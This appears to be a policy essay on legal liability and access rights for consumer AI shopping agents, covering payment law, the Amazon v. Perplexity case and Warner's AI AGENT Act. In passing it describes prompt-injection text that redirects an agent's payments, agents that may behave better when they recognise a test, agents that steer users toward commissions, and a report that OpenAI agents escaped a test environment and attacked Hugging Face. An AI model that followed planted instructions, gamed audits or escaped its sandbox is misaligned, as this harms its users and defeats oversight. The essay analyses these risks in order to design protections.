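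Asking for confirmation protects children only if the request reaches an adult. If a ten-year-old asks an agent for a game and then taps "approve" on a parent's tablet, the parent hasn't agreed to the purchase. The request should go to the parent's device, and a spending limit should apply in case the child knows the passcode. Muse's minimum age of 18 in Britain keeps children from having their own accounts, but they can still use a parent's phone.

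Bartholomew and Becher's point about habits is also more persuasive when applied to children than to adults. An adult who delegates the groceries has usually learned to compare prices and live within a budget, but a child whose family's agent buys everything may get little practice. Parents can provide that practice with pocket money and a trip to a shop, without government restrictions on what the family's agent may buy.

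## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

Spending limits and approval screens won't stop every bad purchase, and somebody has to bear the loss from those that get through. If a company must cover the losses its agent causes, it has a reason to prevent bad purchases, and legislators have less need to restrict in advance who may offer agents or what agents may buy.

Economists usually advise putting a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, an idea that goes back to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Suppose an agent books the wrong hotel room once in 100 times and each mistake costs $1,500, for an average loss of $15 per booking. An extra check before payment costs the agent's provider $2 per booking and cuts the rate to one in 500, which lowers the average loss to $3. A provider that must pay for mistakes will run the check, because doing so cuts its total cost from $15 to $5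 per booking. A provider that doesn't have to pay for them saves $2 by skipping the check, and its users can't see that it has done so.

This only works if people claim. If one affected user in ten claims, the provider expects to pay $1.50 per booking without the check and $2.30 with it, so it skips the check. In this example, the check pays for itself only if at least one affected user in six claims.

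Deciding who pays also requires finding out why the agent bought the wrong thing. The provider usually holds the agent's log, which could be used as evidence against the provider. Other evidence can disappear, because a hotel can change its listing the next day and text planted to mislead the agent can be removed. A rule that presumes the provider is at fault unless its records show otherwise would give it a reason to keep good records.

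The payer also needs enough money. A start-up with $5 million whose agent makes the same $1,500 mistake for 100,000 people owes $150 million, but it can't lose more than the $5 million it has, so it may take risks that Meta would not. Compulsory insurance would help, but it would also keep out providers that can't afford the premium. Strict liability can therefore end up restricting access.

### When an agent's booking binds its user

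Suppose a traveller tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York", expecting to pay about $900 for three nights, and the agent makes the wrong booking. Contract law determines whether she owes the hotel money, while payment law determines whether her bank must refund her, so she can win on one question and lose on the other.

A human agent can bind a principal in two main ways. The agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal asked, as the agent reasonably understood it. The agent has *apparent authority* if the principal's own conduct led the other side to believe the agent had permission. A hotel that receives a paid booking in the traveller's name has little reason to doubt that the agent had permission.

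Software is not a legal person, so these rules apply only by analogy. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid just because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Act doesn't specify when an action is attributable to someone. Forty-nine states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract that no human reviewed. New York, where this hotel is, has its own statute instead. The uniform Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software, such as typing 30 nights instead of three on a site that gives them no chance to correct the error. But it doesn't clearly protect someone whose own agent makes the mistake.

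English law relies on older contract principles. One of the closest decisions is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades between computer programs at about 250 times the market price. The court refused to treat the trades as void for mistake, because the programmer on the winning side had not known of any mistake when writing the software. By the same reasoning, a hotel that sells a room at its listed price doesn't know that the traveller wanted a cheaper one, so the booking probably stands. No court in the United States, Britain or the EU appears to have decided this question for a consumer's AI agent.

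The table shows who probably bears the loss in four versions of the booking. The UK and EU columns apply to a traveller who used a site aimed at customers there.

| What went wrong | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is far dearer than expected | Traveller | Traveller, with an untested refund claim | As in the UK, with a clearer claim against a free agent's provider |
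| The listing was misleading | Hotel | Hotel, or the issuer of a credit card | Hotel |
| Hidden text redirected the agent | Unsettled, probably the traveller if she paid from a bank account | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| A thief stole the agent's credentials | Bank or merchant, after up to $50 if she reports it promptly | Bank or merchant, after up to £35 | Bank or merchant, after up to €50 |

### A room that costs far too much

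If the agent books a non-refundable room for $2,400, the traveller has no complaint against the hotel, which provided what it sold. She also has little chance of cancelling for a refund. British and EU buyers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but the UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 and the EU's Consumer Rights Directive exclude accommodation for specific dates. The United States has no general right to cancel an online purchase. California lets guests cancel most bookings at hotels in the state within 24 hours, if they booked at least three days ahead. An agent that chose refundable rates by default would protect this traveller better than any of these laws.

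Her bank must refund her only if the payment was unauthorised. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) covers debit cards and bank transfers. According to *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors*, the Act treats a transfer as unauthorised if somebody without actual authority starts it and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A traveller who sleeps in the room has had some benefit. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's alert, adds that a transfer counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent credentials to make payments, even if the agent exceeded what the consumer intended. So a $1,000 limit in her instructions might not help her get a refund from the bank. For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act accepts implied or apparent authority, which arguably leads to the same result.

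Goodwin considers this largely settled between users and banks, unless the user had told the bank that the agent no longer had permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. Other lawyers are less sure. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) points out that Regulation E, which implements the Act, also makes banks correct "incorrect" transfers, and warns that banks could have to pay for agents' mistakes. The CBA, the US bank trade body, also finds it unclear how the 1978 Act applies to agents. For an overpriced room, Goodwin's reading seems stronger, since the bank sent the sum it was told to send to the right hotel.

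In Britain, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented, and the payer can consent in advance. Asking an agent for "a good hotel" with no price limit looks like advance consent to any plausible price. The payer may still be able to get a refund under regulation 79, which covers authorised payments made through the seller, such as card payments, if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the bill was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to ask for the refund. EU law has the same rule.

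Whether it covers the $2,400 room depends on what counts as the authorisation. If the traveller's request counts, she has a reasonable claim because she named no amount. If the agent's click at the checkout counts, she has no claim because the exact amount was on the screen. No court appears to have decided which of the two counts.

She could also pursue the agent's provider. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to carry out a service with reasonable care and skill, and the business can't contract out of that duty. But the duty applies to services under a contract, and it is unclear whether a free agent comes with the kind of contract the Act requires. The EU's Digital Content Directive, by contrast, generally also protects people who provide personal data instead of paying. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software too, but only for harm such as injury, damaged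 property or lost data, so it doesn't cover an overpriced room.

### A listing that misled the agent

Suppose the agent books a room listed at $900 and the hotel demands another $150 in compulsory "destination fees" at the desk. The hotel should bear the extra cost. Since May 2025, a Federal Trade Commission rule has required hotels to show the full price, including compulsory fees. The traveller can't sue under that rule, but New York's General Business Law lets people harmed by a deceptive practice claim their loss or $50, whichever is greater.

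Few people would go to court over $150, so a refund through the card matters more in practice. US credit card holders can dispute a charge for services they did not receive as agreed. They can also raise some complaints about the seller against the card issuer, but generally only if they bought in their home state or within 100 miles of home, a test poorly suited to online bookings.

British credit card holders have a stronger right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes the card issuer jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract when the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The House of Lords decided in 2007 that this covers purchases abroad, so a New York hotel booking qualifies. The protection depends on a link between the card issuer and the seller, so the traveller may lose it if the agent's provider charges the card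 and then pays the hotel.

Using an agent also makes it less clear who was misled, because the traveller never read the listing. When a seller misleads a human agent, the law generally treats the person the agent represents as misled too. Courts will probably do the same for software, since people would otherwise lose protection by delegating, but this is untested. If the listing was accurate and the agent misread it, the hotel has done nothing wrong and the traveller's claim is against the agent's provider. A saved copy of the page would usually show whether the listing was misleading or the agent misread it.

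### Hidden text that redirects the payment

In a third version, a hotel review contains planted instructions for the agent to send a $900 deposit to a criminal's account. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank, examines a similar case under UK law. A small business lets its agent pay routine invoices below £1,000, and a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details.

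The business might argue that it never authorised that payment. Its bank can answer that the business gave the agent authority to pay invoices. RUSI suggests that the scope of that authority matters, because permission to pay known suppliers using verified bank details is narrower than permission to choose whom to pay. Current rules don't settle which permission a customer grants when setting up an agent.

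British banks must also reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which someone is tricked into sending a bank transfer. The rules, in force since October 2024, define the fraud as one that manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer". They don't specify whether this includes deceiving the consumer's software. If a fraudster deceives an agent into paying, the consumer could therefore be denied a refund for an unauthorised payment because the agent had permission to pay, and denied reimbursement for fraud because no person was deceived.

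The traveller has a more basic problem, because the reimbursement scheme covers only transfers between UK accounts. She would do better to pay by card, because she could then dispute the charge for a room that never existed, whoever was deceived.

In the United States, the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, classify a transfer as unauthorised if a thief makes it with login details obtained by fraud. If the planted text makes the agent reveal the traveller's password and the criminal then takes $900, she should get it back. If the same text makes the agent send the $900 itself, the bank can argue that she authorised the transfer, though her loss is the same. No court appears to have ruled on this either.

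In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on new payment rules that would make banks refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank. The rules would not obviously help a traveller whose agent followed instructions in a hotel review.

### Stolen credentials and the banks' new terms

The law is clearest about theft. If a thief takes the agent's saved card details and books a room for himself, the traveller neither consented nor benefited. Under the EFTA, she is liable for at most $50 if she reports the loss promptly, but delay can raise this to $500 or more (GovInfo). Under Regulation E, the bank also cannot charge her anything unless it had told her about these rules (eCFR, *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*). The US limit for credit cards is $50 too. In Britain, the limit is £35 unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent.

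American banks have been trying to narrow this protection for customers who use outside agents. In November 2026, Citibank changed its terms to treat everything such an agent does with an account as the customer's own act, and to make the customer bear losses if somebody hacks the agent, according to the Korean report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). It lists JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens among the banks making similar moves. According to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026), the message to customers is that they are on their own. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) is milder. Since 24 November, requests through a third-party AI tool "may be treated" as the customer's own, and the bank may block some tools.

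These terms may not be enforceable. The EFTA forbids agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers, so a bank can't make a customer pay for a transfer that the Act counts as unauthorised. The bank can argue that a customer who gave an agent their credentials authorised every transfer that followed, but this argument is weaker if a thief used the credentials. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether the banks are shifting losses to customers unfairly, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

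### What card networks and agent providers promise

Visa and Mastercard's "zero liability" policies generally remove even the $50 that the law lets banks charge for stolen cards, provided the customer reports the loss promptly. These policies cover unauthorised payments, so they don't help with an expensive room the agent was allowed to book. The customer must instead use the networks' dispute system. It lets a bank reverse a payment when, for instance, a service never arrived or differed from its description, but no standard ground for a dispute covers a room that matches its description and costs too much.

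The networks also decide which business bears the loss after a customer is refunded for fraud. For online card payments, it is often the merchant, but if the card's issuer verified the buyer, the loss usually moves to the issuer. Verification is harder to define when an agent makes the purchase without the buyer present.

Agent providers promise much less. The OpenAI terms that took effect in December 2024 for users outside Europe limit the company's liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone on a $20 monthly plan could recover at most $240 of the extra $1,500 for the room, and someone on the free plan at most $100. British consumer law limits how far a company can rely on such terms. The CMA (2026) says Meta's revised UK terms for Muse are fairer to consumers but doesn't specify the changes.

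### How far the CMA's guidance reaches

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published in March and revised on 30 October, is the most direct official statement of who is responsible for an agent. Under the March text, a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate those affected. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) traces these powers to the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the CMA enforce consumer law directly. The Act is legally binding, but RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not.

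The guidance most clearly covers agents that deal with customers for a business. Most of its examples answer queries, process refunds or run marketing campaigns. If the hotel's chatbot wrongly promises free cancellation, the hotel can't blame the company that built the chatbot.

The traveller's own agent is different because it doesn't work for the hotel. The rule about outside suppliers applies when somebody provides an agent on the business's behalf, but the hotel didn't choose this agent and can't correct it. Holding the hotel responsible for the agent's choice of room would be hard to justify.

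But the agent's provider is also a business, and the traveller is its customer. The guidance includes an example close to a shopping agent, a deal comparison service whose AI asks for people's preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the service to give accurate results that match the customer's criteria and to disclose its links with suppliers. An agent that also buys the deal should meet at least the same standard. In its November statement on Muse, the CMA confirmed that consumer law applies to personal agents and said that a provider's terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. The UK's digital regulators took the same general position in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

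Even if a provider describes its agent honestly, sets fair terms and tests it properly, the agent will sometimes book a bad room. Consumer law punishes unfair treatment and carelessness, but it doesn't require the provider to compensate the buyer for every bad purchase. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home may have no provider to claim against.

### Four possible payers

Legislators could fill the gap by choosing a payer for agents' mistakes. Each choice gives a different party a reason to be careful.

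| Who pays | Care it encourages | Likely effect on price and access |
|---|---|---|
| User | Clearer instructions and more checking | Agents stay cheap, but cautious people avoid them |
| Agent provider | Better models, checks before payment, good records | Higher fees, fewer free agents, less choice of provider |
| Merchant | Accurate listings and pages free of planted text | Higher prices for all customers, or shops that refuse agents |
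| Bank | Payment limits and fraud detection | Higher bank charges, or banks that block agents |

When users pay for an agent's mistakes, the agent looks cheaper but costs them more overall. In the earlier example, a provider with no liability skips the $2 check, and its users lose $10 more per booking than they would pay in fees and losses with the check. Making users pay also puts off the people who might benefit most, since respondents to the Yonder survey most often said that clear protection would make them more willing to use AI. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller called trust the biggest barrier to agent shopping in September 2026, according to Chargeflow, which sells merchants software for handling payment disputes.

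The provider can do the most to prevent errors and prompt injection, because it can test the agent and change it for every user at once. But if the provider were liable for every wrong purchase, users could abuse the rule. A traveller who sees a cheaper room the next day could claim that the agent should have known $2,400 was too much. A price limit makes such claims easy to judge, because the user pays any price up to the limit and the provider pays whatever the agent spends above it. If an agent books without asking for a limit, the provider could be liable for an unreasonable price, which would give providers a reason to make their agents ask.

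Merchants should be responsible for their own listings, but charging them for agents' mistakes would unfairly pass some of the cost to customers who don't use agents. Suppose agents make 100 of a hotel's 1,000 bookings, and the hotel must cover an average loss of $15 on each agent booking. It owes $1,500. If it spreads that equally across all bookings, each one costs $1.50 more, whether or not an agent made it.

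Banks are good at stopping theft but poor at judging whether an agent booked the right hotel. Fear of liability can also lead them to restrict agents. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises (Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). The banks have another motive, since agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more. In Britain, the FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent and what liabilities would follow (Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Unclear liability can therefore close off access even if legislators never decide to restrict it.

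The party that refunds the customer need not bear the final cost. A bank could repay the traveller within days, then recover the money from the agent's provider if the agent broke its mandate or followed planted text, or from the hotel if the listing was false. Banks already handle millions of small claims and rarely run out of money, so this arrangement deals with two of the weak points in the case for liability. The third remains, because the bank would need access to the agent's log to show who was at fault.

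Such a system would need a contract or a statute that lets banks recover losses from providers, and the US bill on bringing one's own agent to large platforms has no rule for dividing losses. The system would also give banks a reason to accept only agents backed by a solvent company. Someone running OpenClaw at home might have to buy insurance, or pay with a prepaid card and risk losing the balance.

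## A legal right to bring one's own agent to large platforms

Amazon, like banks, has turned agents away. It began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, 12 days after Meta launched it. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms they had agreed to. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

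Besides its AI shopping tool "Buy for Me", Amazon has an AI assistant that answers customers' searches by default, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers prepare for AI shopping, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon doesn't want to be the "back end of the internet" and will fight to be its front door.

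If a small shop refuses an agent, the customer usually loses little, because the agent can buy elsewhere. A refusal by a marketplace as large as Amazon matters more. An agent that can't see the marketplace's prices may wrongly report that it has found the cheapest kettle, and the customer has to search there by hand.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The leading court case is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. According to the ruling, Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional assistant that can shop on request. The assistant takes screenshots of each page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

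Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. Comet's assistant entered anyway, without the signal that would have identified it as an agent and let Amazon block it. According to PPC Land, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately altered the signal.

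Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and a similar California law. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick", and Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying". Perplexity also said that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, the law firm Jones Day (2026) reported.

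In March 2026, a trial judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained, though she had indicated that it was a close call. The appeals court suspended her order about a week later and set it aside on 4 August.

The main issue in the appeal was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without Apple itself accessing the store's computers. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas Comet's assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers.

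The judges agreed with Perplexity. Its servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so in their view it was the customer who accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity break in.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Its witnesses said the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which the judges considered an abstract injury to Amazon. Its security expert's declaration described only one risk involving a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon's. The trial judge had accepted that Amazon spent well over $5,000 responding to Comet, but her examples were staff hours spent detecting and blocking it, which don't show that letting an agent in would be expensive.

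Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling covers only the two computer-access laws and does not give Perplexity a right to access Amazon's site. The judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Constantin reports that Amazon has since relied on contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The lawsuit appears to be unresolved as of December 2026.

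The change from hacking law to contract matters to customers because they are the ones who accepted Amazon's terms. A shop may be able to close a customer's account for using an agent even if the agent's provider has broken no law.

The August ruling may also help Meta less than it helped Perplexity. Muse browses from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so one of Meta's computers does contact the shop's servers. The judges left open whether a provider with more control over its agent could itself count as accessing a site.

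### Which reasons justify a block?

Amazon compares Meta's Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison partly fits, because Meta is a large company that hopes to make money from shopping. But Muse can use the customer's own account and saved card, much as a personal assistant would. It would seem odd for a restaurant to refuse a customer's order because an assistant placed it, even though the restaurant can decline to appear in a delivery app.

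More specifically, Amazon complains that Meta never said Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages.

Some of these reasons could justify a block, while others mainly protect the shop's income.

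| Reason | When it could justify a block | A milder measure |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The agent exposes accounts or has a serious flaw that nobody has fixed | A deadline for fixing it |
| Hidden identity | The shop can't tell the agent from a criminal's bot | Admission once the agent identifies itself |
| Server load | Its traffic slows the site for other people | A limit on requests, or a fee above the limit |
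| Returns | Its orders come back so often that the shop loses money on them | A charge for returning them |
| Lost advertising or personalisation | Never, since the customer has chosen to shop without them | Higher sales fees for sellers |

The case for a limit on traffic is that an agent can cost a shop far more to serve than a person does. Suppose serving a page costs the shop a hundredth of a cent. A person who looks at 30 pages a day costs it 0.3 cents. An agent that checks a price 1,000 times an hour costs $2.40 a day, as much as 800 people, but one that checks once an hour costs less than a single person. The shop therefore has good reason to stop an agent from checking 1,000 times an hour, but little reason to exclude one that checks hourly.

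Advertising is a larger sum. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that the tens of billions of dollars Amazon could lose in advertising might explain its objection to Comet. Suppose a marketplace earns $2 in advertising and $8 in sales commission on each order, and agents that ignore adverts start placing half the orders. Its income falls by an average of $1 an order. It could raise the commission by $1, which sellers as a group could pay from what they no longer spend on adverts, so buyers needn't be worse off.

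The two sides distrust each other most over identification. If an agent identifies itself, a shop can more easily protect customers, but it can also more easily keep out a competitor. Agents can avoid unfair blocks by hiding what they are, but then no one can check them. Requiring agents to identify themselves is therefore much fairer if shops must also admit those that do.

### What the AI AGENT Act would do

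Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed that exchange of duties in the AI AGENT Act. He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It follows his 2019 proposal, which would also have let people appoint outside services to act for them online, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* reports an analysis by Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers. Goodman considers the bill the first proposed federal law aimed directly at the power of AI agents, and divides it into two main parts. The first covers access, and the rest of the bill is largely about how agents must behave in return.

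The access rules in the June draft of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) apply to any online platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in at least one month of the previous year. They cover shops, social media, personal finance and AI services, so a bank or chatbot company with enough online customers would also have to admit agents.

A right of delegation would let each user of a large platform appoint one or more agents to shop, manage posts and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". The agent could do no more than its user, and the user could withdraw its authority at any time. Platforms would have to maintain an interface for outside agents, and a platform with its own agent would have to give competitors an equivalent connection.

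Platforms could limit how often agents make requests and charge for use above a reasonable threshold. Any fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. In the earlier example, a shop could recover most of the $2.40 but probably not its lost advertising income. Providers could ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to review a fee.

Every provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents used these interfaces. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

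A platform could refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, one that repeatedly aided fraud or malicious activity, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's published security standards, but it would have to give reasons and send the FTC a public report. The provider could appeal and would have 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that number in brackets, which usually means it is not final.

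In return for access, an agent would owe its user several duties:

- It could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It would have to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in its position.
- It could use personal data only for the service the user had asked for, and not for advertising profiles or sale.
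- It would have to keep a real-time record of its actions and show it to the user on request.
- It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission.

Users could not waive these duties, even by agreeing to different terms. Providers that broke them could lose their registration, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

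The draft therefore opens access in some respects and restricts it in others.

| Question | Answer in the June draft |
|---|---|
| Who may have an agent? | Any user of a large platform, but only from a registered provider |
| Which sites must admit it? | Platforms with more than 50 million US customers |
| What may it do? | Whatever the user could do there, subject to the duties and to narrower FTC rules for sensitive services |
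| Who pays when it goes wrong? | The draft has no rule |

Senator Mark Warner's July announcement, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), describes the introduced bill in similar terms: secure access to major platforms, a duty to act in users' best interests, privacy and security standards, and an FTC registry. It mentions no change to the main design. If the bill has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Warner would have to reintroduce it.

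### Can anyone check that an agent is loyal?

The draft is looser about commissions than the strict duty that the law places on human agents. Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a guide to the draft, says that a provider might earn money from affiliate links, as long as its agent does not put the user's interests second. If two policies are equally good and only one pays a commission, the agent could apparently choose that one, and its provider could keep the money.

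But the draft is stricter about consent, because users could not agree to an agent service that works against them. They also could not let the provider sell their data in exchange for a free agent. This protects people who don't read terms, but it also rules out a trade that some users would knowingly accept.

The duty is useful only if someone can detect a breach. The draft requires a record of the agent's actions but does not mention rejected offers. The record would therefore show that the agent bought a $240 flight, but it might not show that the agent had seen a $180 one and ignored it. Adding the main alternatives to the record would make breaches much easier to detect.

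An auditor can learn more by switching a commission at random between two equally good products. A loyal agent should choose the product with the commission half the time. If the provider has raised that share to 60%, the auditor needs about 200 tests for a four-in-five chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. If the share is only 51%, the auditor needs nearly 20,000.

Software can easily run tests of this kind on a large scale, so an auditor can probably detect any steering that matters much to an individual buyer. A household that makes 30 purchases a year has too little data to do the same. The draft allows certification bodies to make periodic assessments, but a provider may update its model between assessments, and an agent might behave better when it recognises a test. Random checks of real purchases would help with both problems.

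Certification bodies may also depend too heavily on the companies they certify. The draft bars any body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. But a body that gets 40% from each of two providers would qualify, even though it could hardly afford to lose either.

### Does registration favour large providers?

Warner's bill is meant to help start-ups compete with the biggest technology companies, but compliance would cost small providers more per user. If records, security and certification cost $500,000 a year, a provider with 10 million users pays five cents per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $50. Certified providers would also benefit from a legal presumption that they meet their duties, but a small firm may not be able to afford certification.

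Small firms may, however, be worse off without a right of access, because each provider then has to negotiate with every platform, and Meta has more to offer Amazon than a company with three employees does. Even Meta has failed to get access. Start-ups would be better off than they are today if providers could register by self-declaration, with stricter checks only for larger providers or riskier services.

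The draft seems to require providers to register before they get access, but not to complete the 180-day evaluation, so a dishonest provider might operate for months before anyone examined it. Making every provider wait for approval would prevent this, but could keep an honest start-up from operating for half a year. The FTC could let new providers start immediately with low spending limits and raise the limits after the evaluation.

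The definition of a provider includes people who run an agent for themselves, so someone running OpenClaw at home would have to register with a federal agency before sending it to a large platform. A short online form would be a small burden for them, but a certification fee would amount to a ban.

### Does a required interface make attacks easier?

Agents often use websites designed for people, which can mean storing a customer's password and reading whatever appears on the page. A dedicated interface for agents could be safer. The shop could issue a credential that allows purchases up to $100 but not address changes, and could cancel it without affecting the customer's password. It could also send the price and product details separately from reviews, so an agent has less reason to read text written by strangers.

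However, the draft extends the right well beyond shopping. An agent with authority over account settings could change the customer's recovery email address. A flaw in a common interface might expose many platforms at once, and someone who stole an agent could reach every account its user had connected. Allowing agents only to browse by default, and requiring separate consent for payments and account changes, would limit much of this damage.

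Warner cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an AI platform, when introducing the bill, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. The attack shows what groups of agents can do to a website's defences, but it is weak evidence for a registry, because agents can break in without registering and these ones were still in testing.

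Platforms could also use the right to refuse unsafe agents to exclude competitors. They would write the security standards, and a provider could win its appeal only if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted. The draft sets no deadline for the FTC's decision, so a shop could refuse an agent in mid-November and keep it out for the Christmas season, even if it lost the appeal in February. Public reports of refusals would at least reveal a pattern, but a deadline for deciding appeals would help more.

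### Who bears the losses?

The draft says little about compensation. It calls for the FTC and other agencies to form a working group on harms to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", but the text doesn't mention losses to consumers. A provider would answer to the FTC for a "pattern or practice" of violations, which may not include a single wrong hotel booking.

So a platform would have to admit an agent without knowing who would pay if the agent ordered 100 televisions by mistake. That uncertainty gives platforms a fair reason to resist the bill, and would also tempt them to set strict security standards in place of a rule about losses.

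### One standard or several?

Platforms and agents need a common standard for communicating. If 20 platforms each design their own interface, 50 agent providers have to build a total of 1,000 connections. With a common standard, each company builds its side once, for a total of 70 implementations. Small providers gain most, because large ones could build all 20 connections anyway.

The argument against choosing a standard early is that nobody yet knows how people will use agents. A standard written for agents that fill a shopping basket may not suit agents that bargain or buy as a group. Once thousands of companies have built on it, a better design can replace it only if the benefits justify the cost of switching for all of them. Companies that help write the standard may also favour their own products. Visa, Mastercard and others are still trying different ways to identify agents, and an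 official choice would give them less reason to continue.

This objection applies only partly to Warner's draft. The draft would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to identify open protocols or publish model standards within 180 days. It would not directly require platforms to adopt them, though the FTC might. But platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before the institute's deadline, so the largest platforms' own designs might become the standard by default.

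Congress could instead require platforms to let a registered agent search, buy and return goods on the same terms as its user, and leave the technical method open. Identification and the withdrawal of consent are better suited to an early common standard, because a customer who loses control of an agent needs to be able to stop it everywhere at once.

### Leaving an agent

A consumer with the right to bring an agent to Amazon may still find it hard to switch to another agent. *Data portability* and *interoperability* address different parts of this lock-in. Data portability lets a person take a copy of their data to another service, and interoperability lets two services work together while the person keeps using both.

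Suppose an agent has learned a family's sizes, allergies and favourite brands. Teaching a new agent would take three hours, which the family values at $20 an hour. If the new agent saved them $5 a month, they would need a year to recover that $60. The old provider can therefore serve the family somewhat worse than a competitor without losing them, and the difference they will tolerate grows as its agent learns more.

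Warner's draft would give users their agent's record of past actions. A new agent could work out a user's shoe size from old orders, but it might miss an allergy the user mentioned only in conversation. The draft doesn't clearly require small providers to export what their agents have learned. Large AI services would count as platforms, so a user might be able to send a new agent to collect settings from the old one. A direct right to export preferences in a usable form would be simpler and would cover small providers too.

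### Rules in Europe and Britain

The EU already gives people several narrower rights. Under the Digital Markets Act of 2022, the largest platforms, which the Act calls gatekeepers, must let users and the services they authorise obtain the users' data free of charge, continuously and in real time. The Act covers Amazon's marketplace, so a customer in Paris could have an agent read their past orders there, but it does not clearly oblige Amazon to accept a new order from the agent.

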